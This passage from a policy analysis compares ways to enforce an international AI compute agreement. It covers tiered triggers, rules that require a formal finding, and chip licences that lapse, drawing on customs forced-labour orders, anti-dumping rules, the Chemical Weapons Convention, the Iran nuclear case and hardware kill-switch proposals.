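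The palm oil producer Sime Darby Plantation went through both stages, as Mondaq's *Human Rights And Forced Labor Due Diligence Lessons* recounts. CBP issued an order against the Malaysian company on 30 December 2020, relying partly on reports from civil society groups and the media. The evidence already covered all 11 of the signs of forced labour listed by the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency. Over the following year, investigators reportedly gathered matching testimony from workers on separate plantations, while the company reportedly failed to supply data tracing its products. CBP issued a finding effective 28 January 2022. It modified the finding on 3 February 2023, after concluding that the company had remedied the abuses, and the company's products could enter the country again. The number of signs had little room to change between the two stages. Corroboration made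 the evidence stronger, which suggests that an AI agreement should distinguish its thresholds by how independent the sources are as well as by the number of warning signs.

The first stage can be skipped. *CBP Issues Forced Labor finding on products from the Dominican Republic* (Bell, 2024) describes a case in which CBP issued a finding without an earlier order. An AI agreement could likewise skip the shipment halt when a party's officials admit to a prohibited run.

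The record on duration is less encouraging. The regulation sets no end date for orders, and CBP's instructions to ports stand until the agency changes them. *Forced Labor Enforcement Communication Needs Improvement, GAO Says*, the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of a government audit, reports that CBP issued 29 orders between February 2016 and January 2021. By 13 January 2021, it had revoked four and modified three. Not all of the other 22 had stood for long (the Sime Darby order was two weeks old). The GAO (the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress) found that CBP had not published its process for revoking orders and recommended that it do so. Companies can clear their names more easily if they know what evidence would be enough.

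By 29 September 2026, CBP was enforcing 60 orders and eight findings, according to Legal 500's *CBP Issues Palm Oil WROs Against Two Indonesian Producers* (2026). Some of the suspicions behind the orders may have been too weak to confirm. CBP may also have little reason to pursue a finding once an order has stopped the goods, or producers may find other markets instead of contesting the order. Whatever the cause, most of these restrictions are provisional, often with no decision in sight on the accusation. The Sime Darby case went from order to finding in about 13 months, and the products stayed under restriction for about 25 months in all.

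An AI agreement that copied these rules without adding an expiry date could end up in the same position, with a growing list of parties under indefinite suspicion. The comparison is also limited because the United States is controlling its own border under its own law, and the companies it targets cannot retaliate as a government could. Forced-labour investigations are slow, too. DHS allows three to six months just to reach the lower threshold, and in that time a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations several times over. Still, the rules show that officials can apply two standards of evidence for years without treating the lower one as enough to seize goods. CBP continues to issue orders on the lower standard. Its *Withhold Release Order (WRO) on Coffee Harvested in Mexico* (2026) announced one against a single Mexican coffee farm that took effect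 immediately.

### Deadlines and refunds: provisional anti-dumping duties

International trade law has a provisional measure with the time limits that the American orders lack. A company dumps a product when it exports the product for less than its normal value, usually the price in the company's home market. The Anti-Dumping Agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO) lets a government impose extra duties on dumped imports that injure its industry. Proving dumping and injury takes time because investigators need the exporters' costs and prices. Domestic producers may suffer in the meantime.

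Article 7 of the agreement therefore allows provisional measures before the final decision, on three conditions. The government must have opened a formal investigation and given the parties a chance to comment. It must have made a preliminary determination that dumping is occurring and causing injury. It must also judge the measure necessary to prevent injury during the investigation. The government must wait at least 60 days after opening the investigation before imposing the measure, which can normally last no more than four months, or six if exporters with a significant share of the trade request it. These limits rise to six and nine months if the government is examining whether a smaller duty would be enough.

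The importer usually pays a cash deposit or posts a bond, and the goods enter the country in the meantime. If the final decision goes in the exporter's favour, Article 10 requires the government to refund the deposit or release the bond promptly. If the final duty is lower than the provisional one, the importer gets the difference back, and if it is higher, the importer does not owe the difference.

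These rules keep C in the formula low. The importer loses the use of some money for a few months, whereas a detained shipment of palm oil earns nothing and may spoil. The deadline stops C from growing, and the refund reverses most of the cost of a false alarm. In exchange, the government can act on a preliminary view of the evidence.

Chips do not fit this model neatly, because a deposit cannot stop a buyer from using a delivered chip for a prohibited run. Instead of refunding a deposit, the countries that imposed a halt could compensate the buyer for the delay and have its order filled first if the suspicion proved wrong. Compensation would not reduce the total cost, but it would move part of it to the governments that made the mistake, giving them a reason to count C properly when deciding whether to act. The deadline would be easier to copy. The 5,000 missing chips could lead to a halt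 of 60 or 90 days on further deliveries to the same buyer, and the halt would end automatically if inspectors found the crates in a customs warehouse or found nothing.

### What existing AI proposals contain

The closest published account of such a system for AI is an appendix to the RAND working paper on verification. Baker and colleagues set out what a verifier might do with ambiguous findings, in increasing order of severity:

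1. The verifier asks for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission of experts like those in past arms control agreements.
2. It investigates the suspicious site, organisation or group of employees more closely, for example by sampling more of its chips and workloads.
3. It uses more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. Compliance tests could reveal more than a yes or no, and in the extreme case the verifier's staff could read the suspect's code.
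4. In extreme cases, it demands that some or all of the suspect's clusters be switched off during the investigation.
5. The enforcing parties impose part of a penalty, or impose the whole penalty with some probability.

The second step, a focused investigation, also gives operators a reason to keep good logs and avoid false alarms, because being investigated is a nuisance. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, responds to some ambiguous findings by having the facility's physical inventory taken again, which is slow and expensive.

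Partial penalties would discourage a strategy that the simple formula misses, in which a party might break a large violation into many small ones and keep the evidence for each too weak for a finding. If ten parties each had a 15% probability of being in violation, and the cases were independent, there would be an 80% chance that at least one was guilty, yet a state that needed a firm finding would act against none of them. When the ten suspicions concern a single party, a rule that considered each one in isolation would miss the pattern. But a partial penalty has the same evidence threshold as a full one, because halving a penalty roughly halves both the harm to an innocent party and the harm it averts. It also blurs the distinction between provisional and punitive measures, because it would punish a party that nobody had found guilty. An agreement with tiered triggers would do better to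 add up the evidence across incidents and impose penalties only after a finding.

Baker and colleagues do not say how strong the evidence must be for each step, and they set no time limits. Scher and colleagues come closer to specifying the evidence required, but their draft does not follow the tiered order for the use of force.

Other proposals base their tiers on how dangerous a declared activity might be. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review treaty designs that become stricter as training runs get larger. One of these would confine runs above 10^23 operations to a joint international laboratory and ban runs above 2.5 × 10^25. Scholefield and colleagues recommend their own compute threshold, above which a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A state could apply such tiers correctly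 and still not know how to respond to an activity that someone else had hidden.

The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists open questions including what an escalation ladder for an international halt would look like, how governments should respond to potential violations, and which costlier, more reliable checks could follow a first alarm. It suggests that the US government is best placed to work out the response because it has most of the relevant expertise.

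None of these four works sets out the whole design, with a stated level of evidence and an end date for each reversible measure, and punishment only after a finding. The ladder comes from Baker and colleagues, the deadlines and refunds from trade law, and two working standards of proof from the American import rules, although under those rules the accused party is a company and the accuser is also the judge.

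## The case for a formal finding before any measure

The strictest alternative to tiered triggers would allow questions and inspections on suspicion, but no coercive measure before a formal finding. Tiered triggers are designed to tolerate mistakes that do little harm. People who want a finding first think these mistakes do more harm than supporters of tiered triggers estimate, or that a party in good standing should not have to bear that harm at all.

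A similar order already appears in work on chip exports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) surveys ten ways to check where exported American chips are and who is using them. It recommends that investigators follow up whenever there is reason for suspicion, and that officials "proceed with enforcement action if a violation is confirmed". In one scheme, US officials would pick chips at random by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to an American embassy or similar office. If a chip failed to arrive, they would investigate or inspect the site. The paper does not rule out interim measures, though. Inspection reports listing discrepancies could influence licence renewals, so a buyer might lose future supplies before anyone confirmed a violation.

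### Honest mistakes will be common

False alarms outnumbered real ones in the earlier examples, and monthly checks would add many more. To use invented figures, if 2,000 facilities were each checked once a month and an honest facility had a 1% chance of failing each check, verifiers would get about 240 false alarms a year. If two of the facilities were cheating, that would be about 120 false alarms for each violator.

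A country with 100 honest facilities would have about 12 of these alarms a year. If each one halted deliveries to the whole country for 60 days, and the alarms came at random, at least one halt would be in force about 86% of the time. If a halt covered only the facility that failed the check, about two of the 100 would be waiting for chips at any moment, which the country could probably tolerate. False alarms are therefore a strong argument against national halts but a much weaker one against narrow halts.

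Many discrepancies will also be clerical. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned chemical weapons since 1997, requires its members to declare relevant stocks and facilities. At the end of 1999, almost a third of the initial declarations were still missing, according to Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The United States was late with its declaration on the chemical industry. Trapp, a chemist who advised the treaty's negotiators and later worked for its organisation, blames many of the gaps on slow national preparations, ignorance of the rules and a lack of technical or legal capacity. Officials avoided the term "non-compliance" and offered help instead. The gaps were real breaches, but they were not evidence of hidden weapons. If a missing declaration had been enough to stop trade, many states with nothing to hide would have suffered.

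### A halt can break the supplier's own promise

An AI agreement would probably offer its members something in return for accepting limits, such as reliable access to chips. A supplier that stopped deliveries on a mistaken suspicion would then be breaking its promise to a party that had kept its own. General international law places that risk on the accuser. A countermeasure is an otherwise illegal act that a state takes to make another state stop breaking the law. In its 2001 commentary on state responsibility, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, explains that a state taking countermeasures acts at its own risk if it has misjudged the other side.

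Negotiators could deal with this objection by writing the halt into the agreement, since a party that had consented in advance to 60-day halts could not call one a breach. It could still complain that the supply promise was weaker than it looked, a concern that matters to governments deciding whether to join. An importer that doubts its suppliers can also try to do without them. Iran's government, for example, justified enriching its own uranium partly by pointing to nuclear contracts that foreign suppliers had abandoned after the 1979 revolution.

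Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a related fear about chips with built-in controls. If one bloc designed the licence mechanism for the chips of another, bloc B, it might hide flaws that let it "restrict bloc B's chips in unexpected ways". They propose a design that both sides can trust, while a finding requirement would address the same fear with a legal rule.

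Governments have expressed similar worries about the chemical treaty. In June 2018, its members voted 82 to 24 to have the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Trapp and Tang (2021), in *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance*, quote several objectors. Venezuela warned of "coercive, unilateral, and illicit measures against any State whose politics do not suit them". Cuba wanted the OPCW to remain "a purely technical Organisation", with grave cases going to the United Nations. India feared for the treaty's "finely crafted balance".

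These states objected to investigators naming a culprit, so they would probably object more strongly to coercion before anyone had named one. But Trapp and Tang note that some of those voting no wanted to protect Syria, so a demand for proof can come from a guilty state's ally as well as from an honest importer.

It is hard to say how many states would stay out of an AI agreement for this reason. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused state many procedural protections and has 193 parties. But most of them had no chemical weapons to give up, so joining was a smaller sacrifice for them than accepting limits on AI would be.

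### One standard, and who applies it

Each additional evidence threshold adds a boundary for an accuser to argue about, such as the one between "credible information" and "credible evidence" in the MIRI draft. Under a single standard, the only question would be whether the responsible body had found a violation.

That standard need not be close to certainty. The OPCW team that identified the users of chemical weapons in Syria published its methods and evidence, and its standard for reaching conclusions was "reasonable grounds". At the International Criminal Court, reasonable grounds are enough for an arrest warrant but not for a conviction. So a finding-first rule settles who must decide and when, but not how sure they must be. A body that used a modest standard could rule fairly quickly.

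A single standard moves the opportunity for manipulation to the process of reaching a finding, where a government can delay the vote, pressure the voters or mislead the inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the scheme used dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial numbers to replace equipment already smuggled to China, and that one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. A guilty party has a strong reason to prepare this kind of deception if it knows that nothing will happen until inspectors confirm a violation.

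### How the Chemical Weapons Convention separates questions from penalties

The OPCW has a Conference of all member states, an Executive Council of 41 of them, and a Technical Secretariat that employs the inspectors. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state that suspects a violation several ways to seek an answer, and Article XII covers the measures that may follow.

| Step | Time limit | Votes |
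|---|---|---|
| Direct question to the other state | Reply within 10 days | None |
| Question through the Council | Council forwards it within 24 hours; reply within 10 days | None |
| Further clarification | None | The Council may ask for a group of experts |
| Special session of the Conference | Available after 60 days, or sooner if urgent | A third of members must support it |
| Challenge inspection | At least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive | Proceeds unless three quarters of the Council vote against it within 12 hours |
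| Council review of the inspection report | As soon as the Council receives it | Two thirds of the Council to take a decision |
| Suspension of a state's rights | After it misses a deadline to correct the problem | Conference, on the Council's recommendation |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory without first seeking clarification. The Executive Council can block only requests it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, and doing so takes 31 of its 41 votes. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that vote. A decision against a state takes only 28 votes, so it is harder to keep inspectors out than to rule against the state they inspect.

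The inspected state must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance, though it may shield secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. Inspectors report the facts and how much access they had. The Council then considers whether a violation occurred and can set a deadline for correcting it. If the state misses the deadline, the Conference may suspend its rights under the treaty. The Conference can also recommend collective measures if the violation could seriously damage the treaty, and must bring particularly grave cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. Trapp notes that the treaty's own measures do not include force.

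This is close to a finding-first system, but not purely one. Under Article XII, the Conference can suspend rights when a state ignores a request about "a situation raising problems with regard to its compliance", wording that does not require a formal determination. Trapp also finds the treaty vague about who makes such determinations. Members still decide many of their own exports, and some coordinate controls through the Australia Group, an association of governments that restricts trade in materials for chemical and biological weapons. An AI agreement that barred shipment halts before a finding would have to restrain suppliers more tightly than the chemical treaty does in practice.

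### What happened when members suspected each other

By 2021, no state had formally asked the Council to obtain clarification from another, or requested a challenge inspection. Trapp and Tang suggest that both procedures begin with an open accusation, which governments may find too damaging, and that governments may also be deterred by the possible link to sanctions. Even after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Britain accused Russia in the Council but, instead of using Article IX, asked the OPCW for technical help to confirm which chemical the attackers had used. If every response has to wait for a process that nobody wants to start, even a guilty party will face no response.

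Governments have since become more willing to use the clarification procedures. According to Quinn's *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny* (2021), 45 countries gave Russia ten days in October 2021 to answer questions about its handling of the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, five European states said that epibatidine, a toxin derived from a poisonous frog, had killed him, and accused Russia of violating the treaty. Russia's representative called the allegations "absurd insinuations", according to Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026).

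The five states sent a request through the Council on 5 March 2026, and Russia replied on 13 March, within the ten-day limit (OPCW, *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation*, 2026). Britain had told the Council that Russia must answer "comprehensively" (UK government, *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*). France wrote to the Council again on 4 May, 60 days after the request, when members gain the right to seek a special session of the Conference (OPCW, *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524*, 2026). France's second letter suggests that the procedure did not settle the matter, despite Russia's prompt reply.

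The Syrian case went much further. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and reports of chemical attacks there emerged early in 2014. No state invoked Article IX, so the OPCW's Director-General negotiated special missions with the Syrian government. These could establish whether an attack had involved chemical weapons but not who was responsible. A joint UN–OPCW team then blamed Syrian forces for some attacks, but its mandate ended after Russia vetoed an extension in November 2017. The team created by the 2018 vote reported in April 2020 that Syria had used chemical weapons. In July, the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities. After Syria failed to comply, the Conference voted in April 2021 to suspend its rights to vote and hold office, by 85 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions.

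This took seven years from the first reports, and the Security Council never agreed on sanctions over the findings. The United States fired missiles at Syrian targets before the process finished, in April 2017 and again in April 2018 with Britain and France. A requirement for a formal finding that binds only the treaty organisation leaves governments free to act outside it, and they are more likely to do so when the organisation is slow.

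The Council could rule against Syria because no member has a veto and Syria's allies lacked the votes to block a decision. Under the MIRI draft's consensus rule, however, requiring a formal finding before any measure would in effect give the United States and China immunity, since either could block a finding against itself.

### Iran, 2002 to 2006

Iran is a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and must declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's statute separates fact-finding from judgement, much as the chemical treaty does. Inspectors report to the Director General, and a 35-country Board of Governors decides whether a state is complying and reports any non-compliance to the Security Council.

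| Date | Event | Months since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2002 | An Iranian opposition group reveals undeclared nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak | 0 |
| February 2003 | IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei visits Natanz | 6 |
| 6 June 2003 | ElBaradei reports that Iran failed to declare nuclear material and activities | 10 |
| 12 September 2003 | The Board calls on Iran to suspend enrichment and sets an end-of-October deadline for full cooperation | 13 |
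| 21 October 2003 | Iran agrees with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment | 14 |
| 10 November 2003 | ElBaradei reports a long list of breaches; the suspension takes effect | 15 |
| 15 November 2004 | The Paris Agreement widens the suspension | 27 |
| 8 August 2005 | Iran resumes converting uranium, the step before enrichment | 36 |
| 24 September 2005 | The Board finds Iran in non-compliance | 37 |
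| 10 January 2006 | Iran breaks IAEA seals at Natanz to resume enrichment research | 41 |
| 4 February 2006 | The Board votes to report Iran to the Security Council | 42 |
| 31 July 2006 | The Security Council demands suspension within a month | 48 |
| 23 December 2006 | The Security Council imposes its first sanctions | 52 |

The finding took more than three years, but a lack of evidence explains only part of the delay. The Board based it on breaches ElBaradei had reported in November 2003, so it had the main facts for 22 months before it called them non-compliance. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran then. They could offer to keep the case away from the Security Council, and a formal finding would have taken away some of that leverage.

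Support for pressure on Iran grew after the Board made its finding. The Board adopted the finding in September 2005 by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, including Russia and China. Both voted in favour in February 2006, when the vote was 27 to 3 with 5 abstentions. That December, the Security Council voted unanimously for sanctions. It required all states to block supplies for the most sensitive nuclear work and to freeze the assets of named people and organisations, and it promised to suspend these measures if Iran stopped enriching. The United States had imposed its own sanctions on Iran years before, but could not bind other countries to them.

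Supporters of finding-first rules can fairly cite this as evidence that a finding by an international body makes later sanctions more legitimate. The finding was not the only cause, however, because Iran's return to enrichment work in January 2006 gave hesitant governments a new reason to act. Legitimacy also did not make the sanctions effective, as Iran continued to enrich uranium.

The negotiated suspension limited the programme in the meantime. In the Paris Agreement, the Europeans recognised it as "a voluntary confidence building measure and not a legal obligation", and IAEA inspectors checked that it was in place. The two sides argued about its scope, and Iran continued making centrifuge parts for some of 2004. But Iran suspended its enrichment work at Natanz for 26 months, from November 2003 until it broke the seals. The suspension did not require anyone to prove a violation or Iran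 to admit one.

The suspension did not cover the whole interval. It started 15 months after the disclosure, and Iran had begun testing centrifuges at Natanz with uranium gas in June 2003. Iran also chose when to end it, restarting conversion after a European offer it considered inadequate. The Board made its finding 47 days later. Resuming conversion under IAEA monitoring did not itself break Iran's inspection agreement, so Iran could complain that the Board was really punishing it for withdrawing a voluntary concession.

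Negotiators could include this kind of standstill in a finding-first AI agreement. The buyer of the 5,000 missing chips could offer to postpone its next delivery while inspectors searched, and state in writing that it was admitting nothing. An honest buyer would lose little by agreeing, but a guilty one could refuse, or agree and then withdraw as Iran did. The other parties could not then stop deliveries or switch off its chips until the responsible body had ruled.

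## The case for permission that lapses unless compliance is shown

Finding-first rules and tiered triggers both depend on someone noticing the 5,000 missing chips and accusing their buyer. Under the third design, nobody has to make an accusation, because a chip stops working once its owner fails to show compliance, whatever the reason. Similarly, in many countries a car that misses its periodic inspection may not be driven, even if nobody has shown that its brakes are faulty.

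### How an offline licence works

The usual technical means is the offline licence. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a minimal version:

1. A licensing authority decides that an owner may go on using a chip. It writes a file containing the chip's identity number, a serial number for the licence and an allowance of work. Petrie measures the allowance in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor.
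2. The authority signs the file with a private key that only it holds. The chip holds the matching public key, which lets it check a signature but not forge one.
3. The owner loads the file into the chip's memory. The chip itself does not need an internet connection.
4. The chip checks the signature and the identity number, and confirms that the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has already used. It then records the serial number and adds the allowance to its meter.
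5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it refuses to compute.

The serial number stops an owner from using one licence twice, and the identity number stops the owner from copying one licence onto thousands of chips. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles per second would use up in 7.7 days.

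The meter could count something other than clock cycles. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists arithmetic operations, data sent to memory and electricity use among the options. An unlicensed chip could also slow down instead of stopping. Counting operations would match a FLOP limit more closely, but Petrie prefers clock cycles because every AI chip can already track them and his design only needs to turn chips on or off.

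The longer a licence lasts, the more a diverted chip can still do. On the figures used earlier, 5,000 chips perform about 1.2 × 10^24 operations in a week. This is about 1/80 of a 10^26 limit, but more than the MIRI draft allows for any training run. With 90-day licences, the same chips could reach 16% of 10^26. An owner might also save up licences in case the authority stopped issuing them. To prevent this, the authority could ask for proof that chips had used their old licences before it issued new ones.

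A licence of this kind enforces a decision the authority has already made but does not detect what a chip is computing, so the agreement would still have to specify what an owner must show to get the next licence. A facility might, for example, have to account for 95% of its chip-hours each month.

### Remote disablement and chips that enforce rules

With remote disablement, by contrast, chips run until they receive an order to stop. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are in an unknown place, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet. He therefore proposes a deadman's switch, like the control on some trains that applies the brakes when the driver lets go.

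His design would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block would control a simple but essential function, such as routing data, and would not perform it without a recent licence. To get one, the block would generate a random number and send it to the authority, which would sign a licence valid only for that number. A smuggler would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

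Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which would check what the chip is computing by reading the data and instructions going in and out. Tampering with the case would erase the chip's secret keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. The guarantee processors could enforce an agreed rule, such as a FLOP limit, across many chips. They could also certify that a model had used fewer than a stated number of operations without revealing the actual figure. Each guarantee processor would block its chip unless it installed a software update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months.

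| Mechanism | When the chip stops | Works on hidden, disconnected chips? | Who can stop one owner's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote disablement | Someone sends an order | No | Whoever can send the order |
| Offline licence | The allowance runs out | Yes | Whoever can withhold a licence |
| Hardware-enabled guarantee with common rules | A computation breaks a rule, or an update is overdue | Yes | No single party, unless the rules provide for it |

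### What exists and what is still research

Intel's On Demand scheme is similar to the offline licence in that customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip. Many computers also won't start unless their basic software carries the manufacturer's signature, a check that uses much of the same technology. Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its products in 2021. Petrie thinks simple licensing would probably be easier to build than this because the chip would not have to distinguish one kind of work from another. From Nvidia's public documents, he infers that the H100 already has the essential security features. In 2024 he estimated that a software-based version could reach new and existing chips within a year, with a more secure hardware version following in two to four years.

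Progress seems to have been slower. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gave hardware-enabled mechanisms its lowest readiness rating, reserved for technologies without working prototypes. O'Gara and colleagues called research on AI chip licensing "nascent". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes offline licences in its plan for a global pause, but acknowledges that mechanisms needing hardware changes are not ready to deploy.

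By contrast, Barnett and colleagues gave their highest rating to data-centre controls, including kill switches. These can be much cruder, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. That works only at a site the authorities know about and can enter, whereas a licence would also expire on a chip nobody can find. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four include kill switches and three include offline licences, but only Scher and Thiergart's list of verification methods includes both.

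Chips already sold are a further difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to an owner. Some of the rest belong to known smaller firms, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. A licensing rule for new chips would not affect chips already sold, and their owners would have little reason to install a software update that could disable the chips. A design that works only on new chips would therefore take years to cover most of the world's computing capacity, and a violator could use old chips in the meantime.

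### Who has to prove what

The main argument for this design is that the owner already has the evidence. It has the logs, the staff and the building, whereas an outsider may need spies to learn what the machines are doing. If an honest owner can easily answer a question that others can answer only with great difficulty, it is efficient to make the owner answer. If outsiders had to prove a violation instead, a party could gain by keeping poor records.

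O'Gara and colleagues describe how this could work for location checks. A chip that takes longer than usual to answer a timed signal might be far away, or its network might be slow. If the readings cannot rule out that the chip is somewhere it should not be, regulators could assume that it is. The owner then has a reason to keep its connection fast. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to keep false positives from disrupting honest users.

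A lapse may also be less provocative than an order. Every owner would know the expiry date in advance and face the same test, and a party whose chips stopped could restart them by supplying the missing evidence. Nobody would have to accuse that party in public. The need to make such accusations may have deterred members of the Chemical Weapons Convention from using their inspection rights against one another. Article VII of the MIRI draft applies a similar rule to chips whose activity nobody can verify. It requires no accusation, but an official must still order the shutdown.

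This argument depends on the test being routine. If the authority had renewed a country's licences every week for five years and then refused, everyone would treat the refusal as an accusation. Aarne and Petrie distinguish rules that bind all users equally and predictably from discretionary powers that let an authority shut down one user's chips. An offline licence can operate under either. If the authority must renew whenever a facility accounts for 95% of its chip-hours, a lapse is little evidence of anyone's intentions. But if officials can consider whatever they like, withholding a licence penalises a country without any finding that it broke the rules.

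The burden can also be too heavy for honest owners. Suppose a share h of them fail to show compliance at a renewal, because of lost logs or faulty meters, while a share g of cheats fail. In the notation used for tiered triggers, stopping everyone who fails is worthwhile if

p × g × r × L > (1 − p) × h × C

If 1% of facilities cheat and 90% of the cheats fail, the earlier figures for disabling a cluster (C = 10, r = 0.5 and L = 100) imply that the scheme does more good than harm only when h is below about 4.5%, or one honest owner in 22. If an honest owner could usually correct the problem within a day, and C fell to 1, the scheme could tolerate ten times as many honest failures. A quick way to restore permission may therefore matter as much as an accurate test.

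### A working example: the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act

American customs law already reverses the burden of proof for some goods. Under the rules described earlier, customs officers need reasonable suspicion of forced labour before they detain a shipment. But since June 2022, the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, passed in December 2021, has required them to presume that forced labour went into any goods made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region, or by a company on a government list. The government needs no evidence about the workers who made a particular shipment.

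To rebut the presumption, the importer must follow official guidance on tracing its supply chain, answer all of the agency's questions and prove with "clear and convincing evidence" that no forced labour was involved. This standard is much higher than the one officers must meet to detain other goods. The agency must report to Congress any exception it grants. Delay also counts against the importer, because American customs law generally treats detained goods as excluded if officers have not decided within 30 days of receiving them for examination.

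The reasoning is similar to the argument for licences. Foreign investigators cannot work freely in Xinjiang, so a rule that required proof about each factory would rarely block imports. But the importer chose the supplier and can demand its records.

By August 2025, Customs and Border Protection had held roughly 16,700 shipments, worth about $3.7 billion, for review under the act. It had refused entry to around 60% of them and released most of the others. Importers can therefore meet a reversed burden, but they usually did so by showing that their goods had no connection with Xinjiang or the listed companies, so the presumption did not apply. They rarely proved that work in Xinjiang was voluntary, and the agency granted essentially no exceptions in the act's early years.

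An AI agreement should therefore ask owners for something they can document, such as where their chips are and how many hours are unaccounted for. Requiring owners to prove they have no secret project anywhere would probably stop honest and dishonest owners alike. A second difference is that an importer can avoid the presumption by buying elsewhere, but a country whose chips all need licences from the same authority has no alternative while it depends on them.

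### What honest users could lose

A fault in a licensing system could stop everyone's chips at once, whereas a false accusation affects only the accused. Petrie suggests making licences valid for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection. Operators could also fall back on satellite links or carry licences to the site on storage devices.

In the security-block design, a chip's allowance resets to zero whenever it loses power, so a storm that cut both the electricity and the network would leave a data centre unable to restart, even if its licences had been valid for another week. His earlier design, which stores several unused licences on the chip, would handle this better, but stored licences also give a cheat more time. If someone destroyed every copy of the authority's private key, chips that relied on it would never work again, so he recommends keeping encrypted backups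 in several places.

The redundant security blocks that stop smugglers can also cause problems for honest users. If a chip has 10,000 security blocks, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly refusing to work, about 1% of chips will have at least one faulty block, or about 1,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000. Manufacturers already test for defects in other parts of a chip, and Petrie expects the same methods to work here, but a flaw that appeared only after delivery would be much harder to handle.

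According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), one design choice could also increase the risk that someone uses a single compromised guarantee processor to sabotage chips. Baker and colleagues expect that, without a major effort that might include replacing millions of chips, on-chip mechanisms will have irreparable flaws that let owners get round them. They therefore favour adding checks outside the chip. If the licence were unreliable, honest owners would bear all of the inconvenience while a capable state escaped the limit.

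### Who signs the licences

Whoever can withhold licences can stop another country's AI industry. O'Gara and colleagues warn that this centralised control could lead to overreach. An agreement could divide the power by requiring several signatures. Suppose there are three signers, the United States, China and a body representing other countries, and each is unable to sign 1% of the time for unrelated technical reasons.

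| Signatures needed | Who can stop a chip | Share of the time no licence is available |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Any one signer | 3% |
| Any two | Two signers together | 0.03% |
| Any one | Only all three together | 0.0001% |

If all three must sign, the United States and China can each switch off the other's chips at will. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a country that was falling behind could use this veto to bargain for a slowdown or for access to the leader's technology. Either country could also use it in disputes over tariffs or Taiwan. If any one signature is enough, nobody can shut off another's chips alone, but a suspect can license itself, so the system cannot restrain either power. Requiring two of the three is the most promising arrangement because a suspect could not license itself and an accuser would have to persuade another signer to withhold approval. It depends on both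 powers trusting the third signer.

Aarne and Petrie apply a similar idea to hardware that enforces common rules. All the major states would have to sign a change, but a majority could extend the existing rules when they expired, so no state could halt the world's chips by refusing to sign. One serious weakness is that a state that had secretly found a way round the rules could block any change to them, leaving everyone else bound. Aarne and Petrie also suggest always allowing small clusters to run, along with computations that the authorities have already approved. A hospital could then keep using an approved model during a dispute, but the approved computations would have to be ones that no violator could exploit.

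### The dispute over kill switches

In May 2025, members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported advanced chips. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited the calls in Congress for tracking and claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence.

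Nvidia denied the allegation. In a 5 August post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches and should not have any. He argued that a control that lets someone else disable a chip is also a weakness hackers can exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device from the 1990s whose built-in access for the authorities proved to have security flaws. He did not object to monitoring software that owners know about and control.

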